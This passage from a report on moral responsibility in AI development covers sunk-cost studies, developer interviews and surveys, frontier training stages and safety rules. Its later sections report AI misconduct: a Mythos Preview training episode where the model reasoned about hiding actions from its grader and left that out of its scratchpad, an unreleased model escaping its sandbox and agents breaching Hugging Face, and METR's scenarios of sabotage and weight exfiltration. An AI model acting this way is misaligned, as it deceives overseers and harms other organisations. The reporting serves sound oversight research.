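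Participants were more willing to go ahead if they had already done most of the harm. The effect was 0.68 for the monkeys and 0.83 for the homes. When the researchers replaced the monkeys with pine trees and the homes with empty government land, the effect fell to 0.26 and 0.36. This suggests that sunk costs may matter more when the act is wrong. However, the difference was statistically clear only for the highway, and people may simply have valued monkeys more than trees.

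In a second experiment, Meyers and colleagues asked participants whether continuing would be morally acceptable. Those who had already done most of the harm found it more acceptable, with effects of 0.36 and 0.31. These modest shifts are hard to explain by how little harm was left to do, because exactly 100 monkeys or homes remained in every version, and the goal was always pointless.

The norm relies on people debating fairly once the thing works. If their earlier work makes a harmful use seem more acceptable, they may not recognize it as harmful, and the chance of harmful use (r in the worked example) is higher than their stated principles suggest.

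The comparison with a bomb or an AI model is loose, however. Participants who had imagined killing 900 monkeys had a past wrong to justify, of the same kind as the one they were judging, whereas people who build a dangerous capability have usually spent money and effort, and most of the harm is still to come. Participants were also responding to a story, not to something they had actually done. Meyers and colleagues excluded about a third of the people they recruited because they failed comprehension questions about the story.

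### Replications and real effort

Older findings in this field have a mixed record. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw reported that business students who felt responsible for a failing investment put more money into it than students whose earlier choice had succeeded. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Białek and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 365 people and found no such escalation; participants invested more in the more promising projects.

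Earlier work suggested that holding people accountable for their decisions makes them persist less with failing projects. According to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues failed to replicate this in 2021, even in a second experiment with stronger accountability.

The idea that people continue because they hate to appear wasteful has somewhat better support. In *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, Zhu and Feldman (2025) reproduced two of three earlier results on avoiding waste. In one of the two, participants rated minimizing waste as their most important reason.

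In *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) had people do actual work instead of imagining it. Participants chose whether to take on projects with a 40%, 50% or 60% chance of paying a dollar. Each project required solving a tiring arithmetic problem, and some then required a second problem before participants could receive any money. The researchers compared people's willingness to do the second problem with their willingness to start a project that turned out to need only one.

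Work already done made people much more likely to go ahead with a project. In the laboratory experiment, with 36 people, the fitted model implies that a typical participant would start an average project about 75% of the time but continue one about 93% of the time. In the online repeat, with 89 people, the figures were about 62% and 93%.

Those gaps probably overstate the bias. Participants knew when they started that a second problem might follow, which made starting less attractive than continuing. They also faced the second choice only if they had accepted the first problem, which excludes the moments when they were least willing. Comparing easy and hard first problems avoids most of this distortion. In both experiments, people who faced a hard second problem were more likely to continue if the first had also been hard. If the second problem was easy, the difficulty of the first made no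 clear difference. Bogdanov and colleagues caution that hard problems also took slightly longer, so time may have mattered as well as effort.

### Ethical reminders for developers

If work already done distorts judgment, a reminder of professional standards might correct it. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main international society for computing. They told some of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to consider the code, then asked them all what they would do in 11 short cases about matters such as collecting users' data, honesty with a customer and reporting a problem. Being told to consider the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any case, for either students or professionals.

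*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of AI ethics guidelines, treats this as evidence that codes have almost no effect and do not change professionals' behavior. That conclusion is too strong, because McNamara and colleagues measured only what people said they would do, and their samples were too small to rule out a moderate effect. If half of the professionals saw the code, the study had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the code shifted their answers by about half a standard deviation, which is as large as the average sunk-cost effect. Still, the result is discouraging, because a code should have the most influence on people who have just read it. In a 2018 announcement from NC State, the researchers' university, Murphy-Hill supported keeping the code up to date but asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behavior.

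News stories may affect how people judge unethical practices. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that summarizes software research, notes a secondary result from the same study. Participants who knew of a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it. The sample was very small, and the researchers did not randomly assign participants to hear the stories. People who follow such news may already have been more cautious.

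Asking developers to work through a decision might do more than giving them rules to read. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, evaluated RESOLVEDD, a decision method from business ethics, with people developing AI systems. The developers displayed more responsibility when they used it, although they had not been keen to use it. This does not necessarily mean that they would build something different or decline to build it.

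Developers now also write instructions for AI agents that do the coding. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examined 40,079 files of these instructions and found statements related to ethics in 39% of them. Instructions about accountability mostly called for the agent to stop for human approval, and less often for someone to review its output. Requiring approval puts some deliberation before the act, but usually about a single step rather than whether the software should exist. The study did not test whether the instructions change what gets built.

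Experiments with working AI developers are rare. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) found two controlled ones among 161 studies. McNamara and colleagues varied whether people saw a code of ethics, but everyone judged cases about work they had not done. To test the norm directly, researchers could ask developers how a particular system should be used, half of them before they build it and half once it works.

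## What scientists and AI developers say about their own responsibility

Experiments with working AI developers are rare, so most evidence about how they see their responsibility comes from asking them. Engineers who build parts of AI systems tend to agree that the systems can do harm but think someone else is better placed to prevent it. Specialists in AI risk disagree, and put most of the responsibility on governments and the companies that build the most general models.

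### Engineers and the supply chain

Companies increasingly ask people with expertise in AI to work out how their systems might cause harm. Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 such people across four continents for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, and many thought this was beyond their power, their ability or their job. The interviewees, all but one of whom identified as men, included employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects.

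Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity. Since the 1970s, programmers have built large systems out of self-contained parts called modules. Each module does one job and hides its inner workings behind an interface, a fixed way for other code to send it requests and receive results. A programmer can use a module that finds faces in photographs without knowing how it works, and its author doesn't need to know who is using it or why. Large teams can therefore build systems that no single member fully understands. Widder and Nafus argue that engineers extend this separation to people, treating the customers who use their module, and anyone harmed through it, as outside their responsibility.

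Several people or groups often work on an AI product in turn. A camera system that detects intruders at a power plant may begin as an academic paper. Other people turn the method into a free, pre-trained model, and a contractor then adapts that model to the plant's cameras. The participants believed that people have more control over a system's effects when it has fewer possible uses, so those working at the earliest stages looked to people at later stages to take responsibility.

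One university researcher had devised a general procedure for improving machine learning models, with applications he called "potentially endless". When the interviewer asked which uses would concern him, he could think only of general ways people can abuse machine learning. A participant in a similar position compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment. A customer uses the equipment to make gun barrels, and the manufacturer does not know how to stop the harm, "because I didn't make the gun". People who defend dual-use technology often compare it to a gun, but this participant placed his work two steps earlier in production.

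An engineer in the middle assembled demonstrations of machine translation from existing open-source parts. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because other people had written it. He also did not think dealing with biased translations was his job, because his audience cared about speed and accuracy, and any engineer who later built a real product would know about bias. He said the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service.

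Near the bottom of the chain, a technical lead at a company making virtual reality software for defense clients had more control, since his company vetted its customers. But program managers dealt with those customers, and he was glad because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". He thought engineers should not be in those conversations at all. So even though he could see how the software would be used, he left others to deal with it. Thomas Douglas's condition for leaving use to others is that they really are dealing with it. In such a chain, that condition can fail without anyone intending it to.

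Widder and Nafus heard what the translation engineer said as "statements of fact, not attempts to be exculpatory", although these answers sound like excuses. He had begun the interview by apologizing that his project was too simple to be much help to research on ethics, which suggests he wasn't trying to excuse himself. They also noticed that participants often used the passive voice for choices they could have made differently. The same engineer said that his data "was taken from official available sources", which leaves out who chose them.

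His sincerity is good evidence of what he believed, but it does not make him right. Some of the participants' factual claims were correct, such as the claim that someone who publishes a procedure cannot control who uses it. But that applies only after publication, and he could still have thought about likely uses beforehand.

Several participants readily recognized harm once they stepped outside their role at work. One, who worked on a general-purpose framework, found it hard to be asked whether he was helping to kill people with drones, because he could not say AI had never been used that way. Another wanted to know where his software was running and for what purpose. A third learned from an executive announcement that his company had canceled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but wished he could have taken part in it.

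A few did act on their worries. One team built computer vision systems for quality control, and a potential client asked it for what the client called object tracking. An engineer who looked through the client's videos saw garment workers on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night. She realized the system would report anyone who took a break. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away. She was able to assess how the system would be used before building anything because she had looked at the data herself. Another team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into face recognition, which identifies the person.

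Widder and Nafus recruited partly through their own contacts, and they cannot tell from 27 interviews how common any of these attitudes is. They also concentrated on engineers outside the largest companies, which build and deploy their own systems. A frontier developer that trains a model and sells access to it as a service is more like a shooting range, which owns the guns and can watch the customers, than a maker of pipe machinery.

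### The same pattern elsewhere

Nanotechnologists, who engineer matter at the scale of billionths of a meter, divided responsibility in a similar way some years earlier. *Positions and responsibilities in the 'real' world of nanotechnology* (2010), by Arie Rip and Clare Shelley-Egan, also calls this a division of moral labor. In their account, scientists saw their task as making progress and left the ethical and social questions to other people and institutions. The AI engineers differed mainly in relying on people closer to their own work. The translation engineer was counting on the next engineer in the chain, who might well have been counting on someone else.

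Ruster, in *Responsible AI Practices*, reviews the academic literature and finds four common barriers to responsible work on AI: the belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, organizational culture, and modularity, with AI development pictured as a supply chain. She also quotes a 1947 letter in which Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote that he did not expect to publish any more work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". Wiener published the letter so that other scientists could make their own decisions.

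*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports 57 interviews from 2021 and 2023 with 44 AI professionals, 13 of whom took part both times. When asked about social harms such as bias, participants blamed the data more often than anything else. In 2023, a salesman of customer service software said that a computer is only as biased as the data people put into it. In 2021, he had said that developers build "bits on bits on bits on bits", so nobody is accountable for the whole.

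Some developers objected to this. One told his peers that they could not "blindly close our eyes" and blame the input. Another first said that no specific group was responsible, but then reasoned that only the developers knew the data well enough to remove the bias. She was right that knowledge matters, and blaming the data also overlooks the people who selected it. Anthis and colleagues recruited participants from LinkedIn lists of people attending AI events, and half of the participants lived in the United States. They think their participants were probably more senior and more involved in the AI community than the average practitioner.

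### What scientists say in surveys

Surveys can reach far more people than interviews, though with less room for explanation. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, a large scientific society, sent an online questionnaire to scientists, engineers and health professionals in many countries. Wyndham, Albro and colleagues (2015), in *Social Responsibility*, report how respondents rated ten responsibilities on a five-point scale, from "critically important" to "not at all important". Four of the ten bear most directly on building first:

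| Responsibility | Rated it important |
|---|---|
| Take steps to minimize the anticipated risks of their work | 95.8% |
| Consider the risks of adverse consequences | 95.6% |
| Publicly disclose risks | 90.4% |
| Take steps so that others do not use the work inappropriately | 82.4% |

The last of these ranked lowest of the ten, but more than four in five respondents still called it important, which is hard to reconcile with scientific isolationism. Engineers were the least likely of any discipline to call a responsibility important. People working in healthcare were unusually likely to be unsure about preventing misuse.

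Respondents could call a responsibility important without having to weigh it against a deadline, a grant or a discovery. The questionnaire also had no question about when they ought to consider the risks, so someone who builds first and deliberates afterwards could endorse all four statements. Wyndham and colleagues used a convenience sample, meaning whoever they could reach who was willing to answer, and caution that the results do not generalize beyond it.

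*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. A strong majority thought institutions in the field should review work for potential harms before publication. Such a review comes after researchers have built something.

A larger survey followed in the summer of 2024, when a team at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI papers. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), the survey's first report, found that AI researchers and the general public disagreed about who should make sure people use AI safely. The researchers also tended to see AI's progress as inevitable, and they wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning that they would welcome public debate about what to do with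 AI more than about what to develop. This preference is close to building first and deliberating afterwards, at least where the public is concerned.

In the team's later paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 answers into categories. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Another 4% named the problem of keeping AI aligned with human values and under control, and only 3% named existential risk. The two most common worries are about what other people will do with the technology. One respondent worried about how criminals, armed forces and greedy companies would use even rather stupid AI, and not at all about a superintelligent machine going rogue.

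Of these researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a separate 2023 survey. People who expect a technology to do good have less reason to hesitate before building it, but optimism does not necessarily mean haste. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing artificial general intelligence.

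The UCL team gives a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the survey, but it analyzed answers from only 4,260 people, about 4% of those it invited. These respondents may well have been unusually interested in responsibility. Most of them (77%) worked at universities or research organizations, so the results are relatively weak evidence about the companies that train frontier models. The answers date from 2024, and AI has changed a great deal since.

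### Who reviews AI systems, and when

A questionnaire can show that someone approves of considering risks, but not whether they are given time for it at work. Whether people get that time is a main concern of research on responsible AI, the usual industry term for work on matters such as fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of people doing this work, published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the studies with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops.

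Most participants were in Western countries. Only nine of the 161 studies included people from Asia. Deng and colleagues give conflicting figures for the share of studies with American participants, about 80% in one passage and 38% in another, but Americans are the largest group either way. The skew towards Western participants matters because attitudes seem to vary by country. European practitioners often learned about the subject from data protection law. One study that compared Chinese and American practitioners found the Chinese more optimistic and more inclined to see AI as a way to reduce inequality between regions.

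AI developers have become more aware of ethical issues in their work. In studies published up to 2022, many had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed it raised no such issues. Later studies found that even people without a formal role in responsible AI could explain why it mattered. The best evidence of change comes from a researcher who interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and went back to the same people in 2023. The practitioners reported that people around them had come to treat AI ethics as more important. Comparisons between different studies are weaker evidence, since the later studies may have recruited better-informed people.

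More than 120 of the studies found that practitioners often lacked the expertise needed for responsible AI, including those whose job it was. A similar number reported that companies gave responsible AI lower priority than other development work. Managers pushed back when addressing a concern would cost money or delay a launch, and startups had the least time for this work.

Ethical review now happens earlier in some places. Early studies describe companies reacting to bias after outsiders had reported it. By 2024 and 2025, researchers were finding teams that checked their training data for bias and considered which groups might be harmed while still defining the problem. But the available tools mostly test a model's outputs, so they are of little use before a model exists. Companies usually consult users only after settling the main features. According to Deng and colleagues, one common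 failure is leaving responsible AI work until just before deployment, or even until afterwards.

Late review can still change how a company launches a product, but it is less likely to stop the product, for the reasons that experiments on nearly finished projects suggest. The kind of early review these studies describe mostly concerns how to make a system fair or understandable, and a team can do that conscientiously without asking whether it should build the system.

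A few self-appointed advocates used to do most of the reviewing, but companies have since created specialist posts for engineers, designers, ethicists and policy analysts. This division of moral labor can work if the specialists have time and authority, but often they have neither. Many studies describe understaffed teams, burnout and fears that the work was becoming a box-ticking exercise. Formal review boards were rare, and those that existed often lacked clear authority. Widder and Nafus found that some teams had handed their ethics paperwork to contractors, who have even less influence.

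Deng and colleagues also note that most of the studies examined older kinds of machine learning, such as models that predict or classify, and that researchers still need to study frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Practices there could be better than in the rest of the industry, because those companies have larger safety teams than most, or worse, because they have more reason to hurry.

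### Risk experts look upstream

Specialists in AI risk assign responsibility in almost the opposite way. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 experts from 37 countries in a Delphi study. Participants in such a study answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts considered 24 risks, including discrimination, fraud, cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. For each risk, they rated how responsible each of seven groups was for addressing it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily).

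Developers of general-purpose models and "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) received a median rating of 4 or 5 on nearly all of the risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received a 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One participant wrote, "I cannot overstate how much more responsible the 'upstream' actors are", and compared AI developers with social media platforms, arguing that individuals are to blame for spreading misinformation but the platform is the best place to intervene.

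The experts and the engineers could agree on most of the facts. A developer at the top of the chain knows the least about any particular use but has the most influence over all the uses combined. The engineers stressed this lack of knowledge and concluded that responsibility belongs further down the chain. The experts stressed the influence, arguing that developers settle the design that everyone else inherits. For severe risks such as AI-assisted weapons, Saeri and colleagues add that safeguards further down the chain may come too late or be too small. Their argument is stronger for a frontier model than for a translation demo, because a frontier model may serve millions of people and its developer can build safeguards into it.

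The ratings do not show what the experts meant by responsibility, because Saeri and colleagues defined it as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence and asked for a single score. An expert might have given developers a 5 because they cause the problem, because they know how to fix it, or because they ought to act first. The engineers mostly denied capability, so a high score on the combined scale does not directly contradict them. The pipe-machine maker, for example, could accept that his machine helped cause the harm and still say he had no way to stop it.

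The panel was also not a random sample of people who know about AI. Members needed at least two years in a relevant job, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk, and some had nominated themselves. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the panel's members may be more worried about AI than other experts. But self-selection may not affect all the ratings equally, because exaggerating the danger of cyberattacks gives someone no reason to blame developers more than users.

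Even if the experts are right about who ought to act, Saeri and colleagues doubt that developers will do so voluntarily. A company that slows down to make its model safer bears the burden itself, while most of the benefit goes to others. They conclude that governments must change the incentives, for instance through regulation or liability. They also warn that when many parties share responsibility, each may leave it to the others, which is roughly what Widder and Nafus found.

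### AI researchers who echo Oppenheimer

Interview studies have hardly reached frontier developers, so the best-known statements from people who have worked at one come from individuals talking to journalists. Of these people, Geoffrey Hinton, who worked at Google from 2013 to 2023, has echoed Oppenheimer most often. The *New Yorker* reported that at a meeting in London in 2015, Hinton told Nick Bostrom he expected political systems to use AI to terrorize people. Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

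In his answer, Hinton described his motive and contrasted it with the usual justifications for such work. He had already considered misuse and thought it likely. Assessing how work might be used does not restrain someone who then carries on anyway. At the time, though, he believed that AI smarter than people was decades away, which made the question seem less urgent.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, drew a different lesson from Oppenheimer when he spoke to the *New York Times* in March 2023. Paraphrasing Oppenheimer, he said that "technology happens because it is possible". This wording leaves out the people who make it happen, much as the translation engineer's passive verbs did, and fits the sense of inevitability that the UCL survey found among researchers.

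Hinton left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the same newspaper that part of him now regretted his life's work, and he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. Many scientists have offered that as a serious argument, and Hinton was unusual in calling it an excuse while still using it. He also said companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it.

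After winning a Nobel Prize in 2024, Geoffrey Hinton said that he did not feel guilty and would do the same again in the same circumstances, but that he worried systems more intelligent than people might eventually take control. So he still defends having built first, given what he knew then, but objects to continuing that way now. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task, until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and strong public support for building it. That would involve the public much earlier than the researchers in the UCL survey wanted.

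## The order of decisions in developing a frontier AI model

A frontier developer makes a series of decisions between reserving the chips and releasing a model, and outsiders have little say in them. Most formal checks come near the end, when the model already exists. Companies and lawmakers have moved some of these checks earlier since 2025, and in November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed going further.

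### From computing power to release

A company's leaders first decide how much computing power to give a new model. They know how earlier models turned out and can train small trial versions, but they don't yet know what the new one will be able to do. They can still cancel the project and lose only time and money, since nobody can steal or misuse a model that doesn't exist. Outsiders seldom learn much about this decision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things developers could report: how they divide their computing power, how much of their research is done by AI systems, and how well people oversee those systems.

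The next step is pretraining, the main training run, in which the model learns to predict text. Engineers track the model's loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. They often convert this to perplexity, e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as someone guessing among ten equally likely pieces. Engineers can tell from a falling loss that the model is learning, but not whether it could help someone make a weapon.

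The company can stop the training run at any point and lose only the work done so far. But engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run, and a thief who took one could train it further. Partly for this reason, OpenAI encrypted the checkpoints of GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models.

Researchers can also test checkpoints while the run continues. A checkpoint that has not learned to follow instructions may fail tasks it already has the knowledge to do, so a low score is weak evidence that the finished model will be safe. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, compared developers' published safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared features include timetables for testing and commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before safeguards are ready. Each developer runs most of these tests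 itself and decides whether the results are bad enough to stop.

Developers then train the model further, largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless. By now the developers know much more about what the model can do. They are also letting it act, because many of the tasks involve running programs. They can discard a bad version and return to an earlier checkpoint, but they can't undo anything the model has done to other people's computers.

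Claude Mythos Preview is a good example of the later stages because Anthropic published dates as well as test results. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis from the security think tank IST, describes a training episode in which the model reasoned about how to hide its actions from the grader but left that reasoning out of its scratchpad, where it writes out its thinking. Anthropic monitored the training for problems at this stage, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) has a section on how it did so.

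The company next had to decide whether its own staff could use the model. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, according to *Section 1* of an online summary of the system card, Anthropic's public report on the model. Before that, Anthropic held its first alignment review ahead of an internal deployment, a 24-hour check on whether the model behaved as its developers intended. According to *Section 4a* of the same summary, the review had to come before the model was available in agentic tools, which let it act on its own.

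A day is a short time to look for rare behavior. If a model does something alarming in one task out of 10,000, reviewers who examine 1,000 tasks have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. IST reports that nearly all the severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier internal versions, and that Anthropic considered the final model greatly improved. This supports testing before release, since the company found the problems and reduced them. It also means that only Anthropic had the most dangerous versions.

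Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) came out on 7 April, six weeks after staff got the early version, and called Mythos Preview the company's most capable frontier model so far. Anthropic offered the model only to partners, for defensive cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Even at this last stage, one company builds the model, judges its danger and decides whether to release it, so the division of moral labor hardly begins until customers have the model.

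Developing a frontier AI model presents Collingridge's dilemma within a single project. Developers know least about the model when they commit the computing power, while they can still undo everything. By the time they have reliable test results, the trained model already exists and they have to keep its weights secure.

### Why testing before release can come too late

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) compares testing AI models before release to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Such tests suit products that mainly endanger their buyers. METR argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company.

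Thieves may steal the model's weights or the methods used to produce them. Employees may misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons, and METR adds that society probably does not want a few people deciding in secret how to use an extremely powerful system. The model may also pursue goals that nobody intended. It might sabotage research or copy its weights to outside computers, and it could do so during training, before the company has decided to use it for anything.

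METR also argues that training is much less reversible than use. If a company withdraws a model from sale, outsiders can no longer misuse it through the company's service. If staff stop using it, the risks of internal use end too. But if the company stops training the model, it still has the weights, which somebody may steal.

METR overstates the contrast a little. A company can remove the risk of theft by deleting a model's weights, provided nobody has copied them. But it will rarely want to delete something so expensive, and it would still know how to make another. Using a model also has more lasting effects than METR allows, because the code it wrote and the research it contributed to remain after people stop using it. METR is right, though, that a finished model remains a risk when nobody is using it.

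In the example above, theft and misuse by staff both raise r, the chance that someone uses a capability its builders have found harmful. The example does not cover models that misbehave in training, because it rests on the assumption that nothing bad happens until somebody decides to use the result.

OpenAI ran into this problem in the summer of 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) attributes the escape to OpenAI agents that compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A rule that applied only to release would not have covered this incident, because the model was unreleased. OpenAI's response also shows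 that a developer can stop and reconsider partway through development, although here it did so after the damage.

METR considers testing before release necessary, but it wants companies to start testing earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest, and to secure existing weights before building anything more powerful. It also wants them to monitor internal use, disclose dangerous capabilities and protect whistleblowers. METR grants that secrecy about a model gives some protection against thieves, but argues that the public should know what risks it faces. Its most demanding recommendation is that companies forecast a planned model's capabilities and avoid building it if their safeguards could not handle them.

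### How well developers can forecast a model

One argument for building first is that nobody can test a model that does not exist. Oppenheimer said much the same of the hydrogen bomb, and OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests the argument has some force for AI.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after several tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model did reach that level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

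The finished model was hard to test. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the training data might have included some of the answers, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All 20 were in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI says that during this test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

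A company deciding whether to start a training run needs to know roughly how good the model will be at finding flaws, and it has some evidence about that. It doesn't need to know which flaws the model will find, and nobody could have predicted those two before the run.

Developers can predict loss well. Shortly after the training run for GPT-4 began, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss from smaller runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. Kaplan says that developers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. METR also cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), who looked for patterns across existing models that would help predict the abilities of new ones.

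Loss does not, however, predict what reinforcement learning will add. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the figures that Kaplan used. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, which should make it the stronger model, but it scores 137 and o3 scores 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

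An overall score is only a rough guide to any particular danger. Two models with the same score may differ a good deal in their biology or hacking abilities, and a company needs to know about those abilities to prepare safeguards. On this evidence, developers can forecast well enough to prepare safeguards before a run, since they can tell that the next model will be stronger and roughly how much pretraining will improve it, but they still need to test the model afterwards. A forecast is in effect like the cheap, imperfect early study in the worked example.

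### Which stages the rules cover

Laws and company safety frameworks differ in what triggers a duty. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26. A company can calculate how many operations a training run will take before starting it. Safety frameworks mostly use capabilities as triggers, which a company can confirm only when it has something to test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, notes that it differs from the company's Preparedness Framework in this way.

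Developers can easily know in advance how much computing power they will use to train a model, but that amount is only a rough guide to how dangerous the model will be. As training methods improve, developers can build more capable models without crossing a computing threshold.

| Rule | Before and during training | Internal deployment | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (February 2026) | No promise to pause alone | Risk reports cover internal models that could add significant risk | Risk reports cover all public models |
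| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2) | Safeguards once a model reaches Critical | The same safeguards, whatever the plans for release | No release at High until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risk |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Early-warning tests; security for weights | Review before large-scale use of models that could greatly speed up AI research | Review before release at a critical capability level |
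| EU code of practice | Lighter tests at set points; continue only if the risk is acceptable | Security against insiders as well as outsiders | Full assessment and a report to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Published framework must cover security for unreleased weights | Framework must cover internal use; regular summaries to the state | Public report no later than release |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Close to California's | Close to California's | Close to California's |

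None of these rules requires a company to ask permission before it starts a training run. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, but it does not have to wait for an answer.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. On 24 February 2026, the day its staff got Mythos Preview, the company published a third version that dropped this unilateral commitment. It said that stopping alone would do little good if competitors carried on, but that it would still delay development if it believed that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

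Scientists have long defended their work in this way, and the defense is stronger for Anthropic than it was for the bird flu researchers. Rival AI companies are only months apart, and they have not agreed to stop together. But a promise to pause is most useful when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, because that is when it will be tempted to continue. A promise that applies only to the leader gives the other companies no assurance that the leader will stop while a rival is close behind.

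OpenAI's framework covers development as well as release. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. If a model reaches Critical during development, OpenAI requires safeguards immediately, even if it never plans to release the model. With Astra, the company confirmed the Critical rating only when it had a model strong enough to test, so the rating itself could trigger safeguards only for the rest of development.

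OpenAI has since tightened its practice. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before the company could use it more widely internally, and that the company now monitors everything Astra does in a task, including its written reasoning. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed. The article also said that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, so the version in the table may be replaced.

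Among the laws and codes, the EU's code of practice comes closest to a check that continues throughout development. Companies that sign it agree to run lighter tests at set points and to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. They make that judgment themselves but must explain it to the AI Office. The code is voluntary, though signing it is a convenient way for a company to show that it is meeting its binding duties under the AI Act.

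California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that addresses internal use and the theft of unreleased weights, two of the dangers METR had described. New York's legislature went further in 2025 when it passed the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden a company to release a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments removed that ban and brought the act close to California's law, although New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

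After the Hugging Face breach, Lehane proposed another duty that would apply before release. If a model in development or testing broke through another organization's security and accessed its protected systems or data, the developer would have to notify the victim promptly in writing. The duty would not give anyone outside the company a say in whether training continued.

### Proposals to move the decision earlier

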